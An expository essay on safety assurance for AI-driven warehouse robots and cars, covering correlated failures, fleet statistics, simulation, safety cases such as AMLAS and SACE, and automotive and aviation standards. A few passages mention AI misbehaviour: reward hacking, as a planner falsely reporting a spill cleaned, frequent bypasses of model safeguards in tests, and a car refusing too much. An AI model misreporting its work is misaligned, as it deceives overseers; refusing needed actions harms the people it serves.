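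Coincident failures are easier to study in less reliable programs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Each version ran on a million inputs, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain, and the data ruled out independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

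Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams worked independently. Suppose two person detectors each miss 1 percent of encounters, and all the misses occur in the hardest 2 percent, where each detector misses half. Even if the detectors fail independently within that hard group, both miss the person in 0.5 percent of all encounters. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 0.01 percent, one-fiftieth of the actual rate.

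Many inputs are hard for learned perception, such as fog or a person half hidden by a pallet, and models can share weaknesses that no person has. Bloomfield and Rushby mention specially designed image patterns that disrupt any classifier. They accept that a group of perception models is generally more reliable than its members, but they see no feasible way to show that the models in a particular robot fail independently. They also warn that difficult cases don't become rarer as developers work through them.

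Cost used to be the main objection to writing a program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method now that language models can write the versions cheaply. But versions from a single language model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 people, so using one model could reduce the independence that the method needs.

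### A cause that disables both channels

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two parts fail for the same reason at the same time. In the warehouse, a cloud of dust might blind the camera and the laser scanner together, or a forklift might knock the bracket that holds both. Let β be the share of the detector's misses whose cause also disables the scanner. With two encounters an hour and the miss rates from the table:

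strikes per hour = 2 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) × [β + (1 − β) × 10⁻³]

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Strikes per hour | Multiple of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 |

At 1 percent, the robot hits people eleven times as often as the goal allows, although the detector and the scanner both meet their requirements. A better scanner would barely help, because nearly all the remaining strikes would come from the shared cause. If the scanner failed on only 1 demand in 100,000, the robot would still hit people ten times as often as the goal allows.

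The separate tests would almost certainly not reveal the problem. At β = 1 percent, the shared cause occurs once in 200,000 encounters. The detector's test has only 6,000 encounters, and a laboratory test of the scanner might involve no dust. Looking for shared causes directly is more promising. An engineer can trace which parts share a power supply, bracket, window or computer, then separate them or deliberately blow dust at both.

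### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood later found a case in which multiplication is justified. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary one is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no dangerous faults at all. If A is the complex channel and B the simple one:

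P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

Here *p*_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand, but *p*_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could ever make it fail. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the demand, so a demand hard enough to make A fail doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect, and the dependence that Knight and Leveson found doesn't arise. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

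Both probabilities are judgements, and a reason to doubt one can also be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in testing because its engineers misunderstood the requirements, an assessor should wonder whether B's engineers did too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C, which gives a bound of roughly C + *p*_A × *p*_B. They think an assessor could defend a C as low as 10⁻⁷, but suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value.

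This cautious value would be a problem for the picking robot. With *p*_A at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the stop function is imperfect, the product is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is exactly the goal's limit per encounter. Adding a C of 10⁻⁵ raises the bound to 21 times that limit. The manufacturer would then gain more by checking the shared requirements than by improving either channel.

Littlewood and Rushby also hold that a single failure or discovered fault invalidates a claim of perfection, and that the engineers must then replace the whole channel. The scanner stops detecting a worker who climbs onto a pallet, so in its original form it has a known fault and *p*_B is 1. Its designers would have to add the manual reset, or some other remedy, and then make the case for perfection again. Even then, the bound covers only design faults, and the rate of random hardware failures must be added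 to it.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Driverless cars have provided far more operating data than any warehouse trial could. In November 2026, Fortune reported an analysis by Waymo that covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The comparison is observational. It sets the cars' crash rate against a benchmark for human drivers, and nobody assigned trips at random to one or the other. Injury crashes are common enough that chance can't explain such a large gap over this distance. The benchmark is easier to question, because an analyst has to decide which roads and drivers are comparable and how to allow for crashes that people never report. But even if the benchmark had overstated the human rate by a factor of two, Waymo's cars would still have had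 64 percent fewer injury crashes.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 deaths per billion miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would show only that its rate was below about 11 per billion miles, which is roughly the human rate. Showing a death rate 82 percent lower would take around 1.5 billion miles without a death.

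Rare interactions are even harder to detect. If the situation behind Cruise's dragging crash occurs once every 100 million miles, the lowest frequency in the company's estimate, a fleet has a 7 percent chance of driving 270 million miles without encountering it. If it occurs once every billion miles, the chance is 76 percent. Comparisons of injury rates also leave out dangerous manoeuvres that injure nobody. When a car drives into a closed freeway lane and out again, the trip adds to its injury-free miles.

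The average also describes cars that have since changed. They drove almost all of those miles before the construction-zone update was complete.

### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Computers can now run as many trials as Butler and Finelli considered out of reach. If a simulated encounter takes ten seconds, 1,000 processors can run 6 million of them in 17 hours, and repeat them after every update. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and agreed that fast computers had eased the statistical problem. They thought the doubt then shifted to whether the simulated surroundings are right and whether the program that marks each run as safe or unsafe can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that others had attributed to them. How much a test can show depends on the system and the evidence available for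 it.

A simulator that leaves out even a rare hazard can greatly underestimate the strike rate. Suppose the simulated robot gets through 6 million encounters without a strike, but one real encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator omits, such as glare from shrink-wrapped pallets. If the robot hits the person in half of those encounters, its real strike rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, a hundred times the limit. Running more simulations would never reveal this. To show by observation alone that such omissions are rare enough, the manufacturer would have to watch millions of real encounters, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

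Simulators are better at finding faults than at proving their absence. Testers can place a kneeling worker behind every pallet and vary her distance, her clothing and the light, instead of waiting for the situation to occur. Damera and colleagues found the fault in their unsafe controller by this kind of search. If a simulated robot hits a worker, the result is useful even when the simulator is crude, because engineers can stage the same situation with a dummy and see whether the real robot hits it.

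What testers can't do is treat the failure rate in hand-picked scenarios as the rate in use. If a detector misses 5 of 500 kneeling workers, that is 1 percent of a group chosen for its difficulty. To get the overall rate, they have to weight each situation *s* by how often it occurs:

P(miss) = Σ P(*s*) × P(miss | *s*)

If one encounter in 100 involves kneeling, those misses add 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate, a fifth of the detector's allowance. At a site where people kneel ten times as often, the misses would add 10⁻³, twice the allowance.

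### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this weighted sum into a method for learning from field data. The detector can run in shadow mode, processing real images without influencing the robot. The engineers divide the operating domain into situations, such as "rain, at night", and count successes and failures separately in each. If they are only 80 percent sure which situation applied, they count 0.8 of the observation toward that situation and 0.2 toward the alternative.

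Each situation gets an estimate and a measure of ignorance. For *r* successes and *f* failures, with no prior reason to expect either:

estimate = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *f* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *f* + 2)

With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. As the counts grow, the estimate depends more on the data. Herd and colleagues applied this method to a detector trained on driving images, counting how many of the people in a set of test images the detector found.

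| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise but obscures the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues say that the high uncertainty there calls for more data or a ban on operating in such conditions. The ban seems the better immediate response because the detector is almost certainly worse in fog than in clear daylight. If the 22 observations in fog are treated as independent cases, the true share is between about 8 and 45 percent.

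When Herd and colleagues recombine the figures for the separate situations, the estimate for the person class is still 65 percent, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled figure. The separate figures become more useful when the detector moves to a new site. An integrator who knows how often each situation occurs there could weight the figures accordingly, and so reuse the supplier's component evidence in a different system. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini said that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Figures for each situation make this partly possible, as long as the situations capture whatever makes reliability differ between environments.

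The method that Herd and colleagues tested counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead. If misses cluster among people in dark clothing, "clear, night" is also too broad a category, but narrower categories can leave too little data in each. Five kinds of lighting, five postures, five kinds of load and five degrees of obstruction make 625 situations, so 6,000 encounters leave an average of fewer than ten for each. By the rule of three, ten encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate is below roughly 30 percent. The method also gives old observations as much weight as new ones, even if the detector's performance has changed. The estimates could support claims about a planner or a complete robot, but Herd and colleagues have so far tested the method only on single components.

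### Faults that appear late

The rule of three also gives the number of encounters needed to find a fault. A fault that occurs in one encounter in 100 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 encounters, so a trial of a few weeks will catch most faults of that kind. These include faults that tests of the separate parts tend to miss, such as late messages, brakes too weak for a full load, and workers stepping into the same bay as the robot.

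Near misses are more common than strikes, so testers can measure their rate with fewer encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring lesser claims, such as that a car keeps a metre away from pedestrians, because violations are a sign that something isn't working as intended. If the claim is that the picking robot comes within a metre of someone in at most one encounter in 100, 300 encounters without a near miss are enough to support it. Testers can't work out the strike rate from this unless they know how often a near miss turns into a strike, but a rising number of near misses is a good reason to stop and investigate.

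Scripted testing can miss a mistake in the requirements, however much of it is done, because testers use the same requirements to decide what counts as a pass. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators traced the accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them. Aviation's checks are slow and expensive, so makers of cheaper robots may not verify their systems as well. Even so, the aviation record suggests that late testing is weakest at finding the most serious mistakes.

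Those are also the most expensive mistakes to correct in a finished robot. If a trial shows that the stopping zone is too small for heavy loads, the manufacturer can enlarge it in the settings and accept more stops. But if a worker climbs onto a pallet once in 5,000 encounters, a trial of 300 encounters has only a 6 percent chance of including this. Even if it does, the scanner is already bolted near the floor, too low to detect the worker. The manufacturer can add a reset button, which a worker must walk over and press after every stop, or fit a second scanner higher up, which requires a new mounting, new wiring and testing the stop on another 3,000 demands.

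## Safety cases: arguing from component evidence to system safety

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. No feasible test can show that the picking robot hits someone at most once in a million hours, so its manufacturer has to support that claim by combining test results with hazard analysis, design documents and facts about the warehouse.

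*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways adopted them later, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets goals, and the company has to argue that it has met them. This suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, but it also means that the company, which has the most to gain from approval, writes the argument.

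### A safety case for the picking robot

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a fact that people can trust, and an argument is the rule that connects them. Together they form a tree, with a claim such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse" at the top. A strategy splits this claim into smaller ones, perhaps one for each hazard, until evidence can support each one directly. The writer also records assumptions, which the case uses but doesn't prove.

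For the hazard of a fast arm near a person, the claim is that the robot strikes someone at most 10⁻⁶ times an hour. It might rest on six smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 encounter in 2,000 | 6,000 staged encounters without a miss | Detector's supplier |
| The scanner stop fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | 3,000 demands without a failure, and hardware failure rates | Suppliers of the stop's parts |
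| The two almost never fail for the same reason | Inspection of brackets and power supplies, dust tests | Integrator |
| The robot stops in time with its heaviest load | Braking tests on the warehouse floor | Integrator |
| The staged encounters resemble real ones | Records of how often people kneel, climb or carry boxes | Integrator and operator |
| The robot meets at most two people an hour | Counts in the aisle | Operator |

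Component evidence supports the claims about the detector's miss rate and the scanner's failure rate. No supplier could support the other four, because they concern the assembled robot or the site. The claim that the hazard list is complete enough also concerns the whole system and is the hardest to support.

On SRI's *assurance cases* page, Rushby argues that the evidence at the ends of the branches and the reasoning above it need different tests. The evidence raises a question about knowledge, such as whether 6,000 encounters justify a belief about the detector, while checking that the six claims imply the one above them is a matter of logic. A case can therefore fail even with flawless evidence, because multiplying the two failure rates is a mistake if the writer leaves out the claim about shared causes, however carefully the suppliers measured those rates.

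Doubts about individual claims also add up. If an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of the six claims, and the conclusion needs all of them, her confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 70 percent (1 − 6 × 0.05).

### AMLAS: the case for a learned component

Engineers at the University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, to build the branch of the tree that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages. For the person detector they would go roughly like this:

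1. **Scoping.** The robot's safety engineers give the detector's developers a requirement, with a description of the robot and the warehouse. The requirement can be milder if a scanner or a person can catch the detector's errors.
2. **Safety requirements.** The developers turn this into quantities they can measure on a model. In a driving example, "identify pedestrians" becomes detecting anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose.
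3. **Data.** They specify what the pictures must contain. For the warehouse, that includes pictures from the height of the robot's camera, enough kneeling people, and a rule for labelling someone half hidden by a pallet.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, test it on data set aside for this, and record why they chose its type and settings.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement on data that the developers have never seen.
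6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the robot, test it there, and monitor assumptions such as the light level.

Two medical examples show why the data needs attention. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6 percent male. In another study, an eye-disease model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote, so some of its apparent errors had come from the labels.

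*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the learned component of an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. All of them depend on AMLAS's stated assumption that the system's engineers have given the component the right requirements. If the integrator later removes the scanner, the detector's AMLAS case remains as valid as before, although the robot may now hit people a thousand times as often. AMLAS is also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, so it fits the detector much better than the planner or the arm's vision-language-action model.

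### Starting from the whole system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's eight-stage method for the complete machine. Engineers describe where the machine will work, look for hazardous scenarios there, and define how it must behave to be safe in them. They turn this into requirements, design the machine to meet them, and deal with any new failures the design introduces, repeating these steps for each subsystem. They also argue that the machine stays safe outside its operating domain, and finally verify the result.

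The description of the surroundings needs the right amount of detail. For an office delivery robot, listing only "walls" and "doors" is inadequate, because laser sensors may not detect translucent ones. Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a place like a city street, so some hazardous ones will go unassessed.

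The stage on operation outside the domain covers situations that a component's developer has little reason to consider. For example, a technician might steer the picking robot by hand to a sloping loading bay for repairs. The aisle tests don't show whether its brakes will hold on the slope, so the safety case needs a separate argument for such trips.

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, considers one machine at a time and stops at deployment. It leaves learned components to AMLAS. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines the two under a wider claim. Habli and colleagues start with the ethical questions of who bears the risk and how far the safety measures reduce privacy, fairness or freedom. The next level is the argument for the system, which follows SACE, and the level below that contains arguments for the system's models. The argument for a model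 trained for one purpose follows AMLAS. The argument for a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind the robot's planner, uses evidence from capability tests, audits and attempts to make the model misbehave.

Habli and colleagues illustrate a link between the levels with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors identify the hazard of giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and developers then penalise the model in training for recommending it. The component is designed for safety, but developers could learn what to penalise only from the analysis of its use. The part of BIG for general-purpose models is much less developed, since Habli and colleagues can point only to preliminary templates and examples.

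### When one model replaces the components

AMLAS and SACE work best when engineers can split a machine into parts, each with its own requirements. A vision-language-action (VLA) model merges most of these parts into one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs driving actions and a commentary.

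The safety case is divided by function and situation because there are few components to argue about. The functions include interpreting the camera's images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. The nine situations include waiting at an intersection, overtaking and reversing. Claims about instructions have to refer to a situation because the same instruction can be safe in one and dangerous in another. For example, an order to reverse is harmless on an empty road but dangerous when a pedestrian is behind the car.

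Yu and colleagues offer two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Ordinary hazard analysis would produce only the first, so they extended the analysis to cover the results of obeying a safe instruction. This is useful because a car that refuses too much can also be dangerous, for example if it refuses to pull over for a passenger who feels ill.

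The functions don't behave like separate components, even though a diagram of the argument shows them that way. If the model overlooks the pedestrian behind the car, it will probably neither brake for her nor refuse the order to reverse, so an assessor can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail. Retraining the model to refuse more reliably may also change how it interprets images, which puts the evidence for every other function in doubt. In the picking robot, the person detector's test results at least remain valid when the planner is replaced.

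The case also covers only the CARLA driving simulator, and Yu and colleagues don't report measurements of how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. They show how such an argument could be organised, but the evidence needed to make it convincing is still missing.

### Updating confidence during operation

A safety case can become outdated when the surroundings change. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, adjust the confidence in a claim while the system runs. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The uncertainty has the same formula as in *CUBICS*. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the other two are:

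belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

One example is a traffic cone detector for cars driving through roadworks. In design tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then increased the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time. It counts an image as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten images without a violation raise the belief a little. If two of the ten are violations, the disbelief for that window is 2/12, or 0.17, and the method immediately shifts belief in the claim towards disbelief in proportion to that value. Ordinary counting would add the eight successes and two failures to the design tests, which would lower the success rate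 only from 95.7 to 95.6 percent.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this strong reaction because a violation may mean that the claim no longer holds. The reaction makes the method a good alarm, but the result no longer estimates how often the detector works, so engineers shouldn't use it to calculate strikes per hour. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when they show the same scene.

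The monitor also needs a way to identify what the detector missed, which is a harder problem. The simulator supplied the true positions of the cones, but a warehouse has no equivalent source for the positions of people. The picking robot's monitor could count the times when the scanner triggers a stop and the detector has reported nobody. It would wrongly count some stops caused by trolleys, and it would not count the people both sensors miss, which is the failure that leads to the robot hitting someone.

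### Confirmation bias and missing measurements

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the main complaints about safety cases. Writers get little guidance on building a good argument, the method depends on the culture of regulation, and it handles uncertainty poorly. The method also encourages confirmation bias, because someone arguing that a robot is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. For example, the writer could record 3,000 successful scanner stops but never consider what happens when a worker climbs onto a pallet.

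A safety case can also become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues note that a review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted this danger. Hawkins argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that a better process, in which the writers look for ways the system may be unsafe, might solve these problems, but better notation won't. McDermid and colleagues discuss a further step, in which the developer writes a safety case, a separate team writes a "risk case" against it, and the regulator receives both. This seems the stronger remedy, because it gives the second team a reason to look for hazards like the worker on the pallet. That team would need access to the design and enough time to study it.

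The complaint that there is little evidence for safety cases is harder to answer. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the related criticism that safety cases give false assurance, since an adequate one is very difficult to write or review. Good evidence would probably be hard to collect, because industries tended to adopt safety cases after disasters, when they were changing other things too. Until such evidence exists, a safety case deserves no more trust than the measurements in it, however clear its diagram is.

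### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Whoever writes the safety case must decide how much of it should depend on the AI behaving well. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want to minimize that dependence. They urge engineers to build systems that "Use AI Safely" instead of trying to align AI models. Engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but nobody knows exactly how a large learned model works. Training suppresses many harmful outputs but leaves a huge number of rare defects. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore guard the model from outside, much as in the architectures of Winther and Fredriksen. They want policymakers to encourage or require monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms, especially where the risk is high.

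This position fits collision hazards best, because the argument for the picking robot's laser scanner does not depend on which model moves the arm.

Developers who build safety into robot models start from hazards that no scanner can detect. For example, a home robot told to tidy the bathroom might put a grandmother's heart tablets in the low drawer where a toddler keeps his bath toys, without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance. A guard that could prevent this would have to recognise the tablets, identify them as dangerous to small children and infer who opens that drawer, so it would need about as much understanding as the model it guards.

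Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They expect the checking to involve more AI when AI provides most of a system's function, and they admit that correct behaviour is hard to specify at all for open-ended office work. They also call internal tuning "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, which is a milder position than their slogan.

They could still reply that a guard may have a narrower job than the model. A checker that only decides whether two products react dangerously doesn't need data about shelves or orders, and testers can try it on thousands of pairs with known answers. This works for bleach and ammonia in the warehouse but not for the tablets, because nobody can list in advance every way to store something badly in a home.

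An AI guard also tends to share the blind spots of the planner it checks. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, and that two versions of one general-purpose model may too. If half of the planner's dangerous orders come from a gap in knowledge that the guard shares, the guard can catch at most the other half.

The best evidence against relying on the model is the test in which GPT-6 Astra recognised that closing a microwave door was dangerous for a cat, planned to avoid the cat, and then hit it. Better training may make such failures rarer, but developers have no way to show that they happen less than once in a million attempts. The model also can't compensate for a failed brake, even if its judgement is perfect.

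Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have the better argument about collisions. For the tablets, the main protection is the model's own judgement, and a safety case can justify only a modest claim about that. If that claim is too weak, the manufacturer can narrow the task, for instance by barring the robot from handling medicines. The system would still have to recognise medicines, but testers can measure how well it does so.

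### Connecting tests of models to uses of robots

McDermid and colleagues call work on general-purpose models "upstream" and work on a machine in its actual use "downstream". Upstream tests can show that tens of percent of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed, whereas downstream targets may be one failure in a million. The upstream figure matters less for a warehouse planner that receives orders only from a secure database than for a home robot that takes instructions from any visitor.

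To connect upstream research with downstream engineering, McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream researchers describe general ways models go wrong, which downstream engineers could use as prompts in hazard analysis. One is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. For the picking robot, an engineer might ask whether the planner could report a spill as cleaned up when it isn't. Another is a change in the model's surroundings, which might lead an engineer to ask whether road signs in a new country look different or mean something else. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and it needs people who know both fields.

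*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases for AI alignment borrow their name and basic method from safety-critical industries but differ considerably from long-established practice there. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) see gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and that of conventional safety-critical systems. They expect that a combination of extensions to the conventional methods may partly reduce these gaps.

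Some gaps are more contractual than scientific. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which that company may update outside the system owner's control. If the picking robot's planner runs on a vendor's servers, the integrator's test results could become outdated overnight without anyone at the warehouse knowing. The integrator can ask the vendor for a fixed version, or at least for notice of every change, and keep the robot out of the shared aisle until each new version has passed its tests.

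## Approving components for cars and aircraft

A manufacturer that buys a component wants to reuse the supplier's safety evidence. The car industry has a formal procedure for this, under which a supplier can finish most of the safety work on a part before anyone has designed the car. Aviation authorities are more reluctant to allow such reuse; they approve the complete aircraft. In both industries, the supplier has to make assumptions about what will surround the part, and someone has to check them later.

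### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012) explains that cars needed their own standard partly because IEC 61508 was written for industrial plants, where a safety function can be separate from the ordinary controls. This is not always possible in a car, because the steering and brakes are ordinary controls that people's safety depends on.

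A safety element out of context is a part that a supplier develops to ISO 26262 without knowing the final car. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, explains the procedure for software. The supplier writes down the safety requirements that a carmaker would probably have set, gives each one an integrity level and develops the part to meet them. It also writes a safety case for the part, and a safety manual that lists its assumptions about how carmakers will use it. The carmaker then has several duties:

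- Check that the assumed requirements match the ones derived from the car's own hazards.
- Make sure that every assumption of use is true in this car.
- If either check fails, add safety measures or choose another part.
- Meet any remaining safety requirements some other way.

*Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, also requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook this work.

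ZVEI's guide also analyses the software of a steering lock, which must never engage while the car is moving. The software receives the car's speed from another computer. If it receives a speed of zero while the car is moving, it will lock the wheel even if its own code has no bugs. The guide's solution is for the software to accept a zero only if the message passes a check for corrupted or missing data. That check can't detect whether the other computer measured the speed wrongly, so the analysts also require the car's designers to supply the speed signal at ASIL D. A supplier who sold such a lock out of context would have to state this requirement as an assumption in the manual, and could not ensure that the carmaker read it.

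The same split applies to the computers that run AI models. For example, a computer might have an ASIL D certificate as a safety element out of context. Its supplier assumed that the computer must detect its own faults within 50 milliseconds and report them on a separate wire, and that the carmaker would connect the wire to something that brings the car to a safe state. The certificate covers the detection and reporting, but the carmaker is responsible for the response. In a car with an attentive driver, switching off lane keeping and sounding a warning may be enough. A driverless car needs something other than the faulty computer to stop it, such as a second computer.

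The certificate doesn't cover the models either. A person detector that misses kneeling workers will still miss them on a certified computer. A buyer therefore needs the certificate itself, with the exact version, the assumed requirements and the conditions, because "ASIL D" in a brochure doesn't give these details.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, including malfunctions in how systems interact. It explicitly excludes nominal performance, or how well a system works when nothing is broken. This is a large gap for learned components. For example, Uber's test car in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure before it killed a pedestrian.

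ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills the gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from an inadequate specification, inadequate performance or foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person behind a pallet, that could turn a weakness into a hazard. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting the operating domain. They can only search for unknown ones, using varied tests and road data, and argue that those remaining are rare enough, though the rule of three also limits this argument.

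In the Tempe case, a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk would have been a triggering condition. An ISO 21448 analysis would have made someone responsible for telling the software's designers what Uber's operators knew about such pedestrians.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. Developers take safety requirements from the vehicle, pass them to the AI element, specify and check the training data, argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, and keep monitoring after release. The approach is similar to AMLAS and, like it, depends on receiving the right requirements.

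UL 4600 starts from the complete autonomous vehicle. The National Academies call the standard a good example of how to develop safety cases. The safety case has to cover the vehicle's design, maintenance and updates, and the people around it. A certified computer or a well-tested detector can provide evidence for the case, but the developer still has to argue that the evidence applies to the particular vehicle.

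| Document | Source of harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | System and component; allows parts developed out of context |
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses with no fault present | Vehicle function, traced to its components |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI elements | Component, with requirements from the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Anything that makes an autonomous vehicle unsafe | System |

A carmaker could follow the first three standards and still lack a convincing argument that a driverless car is safe. UL 4600 requires that argument but can't supply the missing measurements.

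### Approval of the whole aircraft

Rushby (2002) notes in the slides *Modular Certification* that civil aviation authorities certify nothing smaller than a complete aeroplane or engine. They do approve some equipment separately. In the United States, a Technical Standard Order sets minimum performance for a type of article, such as an altimeter or a radio. An authorised manufacturer may make the article and mark it as meeting the order, but the installer needs a further approval, which considers the aircraft.

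The requirements for a part come from the aircraft's hazard assessment. Engineers classify each failure by its worst credible effect. This classification determines how often the failure is allowed to occur and how rigorously they must develop the parts involved.

| Worst effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
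| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Engineers have so far divided the rates only among hardware items. The assurance level sets how much effort goes into finding and correcting development errors in both hardware and software. Pai expects authorities to require both a rate and an assurance level for a learned component.

The requirements for the network that looks for No Entry signs depend heavily on the rest of the aircraft. The loss of its alert counts as minor because the pilot is also watching for the signs. If it counted as major, perhaps because a later design relied less on the pilot, and everything else in Pai's calculation stayed the same, the limit on overlooked signs for the same network would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per taxi operation. The permitted miss rate per image would fall only from about 12 to 6 percent, because the formula treats the 12 images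 as independent. Verification of overlooked signs can't rely on that assumption, so it would become a hundred times harder.

### Rushby's conditions for modular certification

Aircraft makers would save a great deal if they could approve a component once and use it in many aircraft. In *Modular Certification*, a report for NASA revised in 2002, Rushby (2001) asks when this could work. He first explains why it is difficult. Engineers define a component's interfaces for normal operation, but much of certification concerns failures, and a broken component can cause harm in ways that bypass its interfaces.

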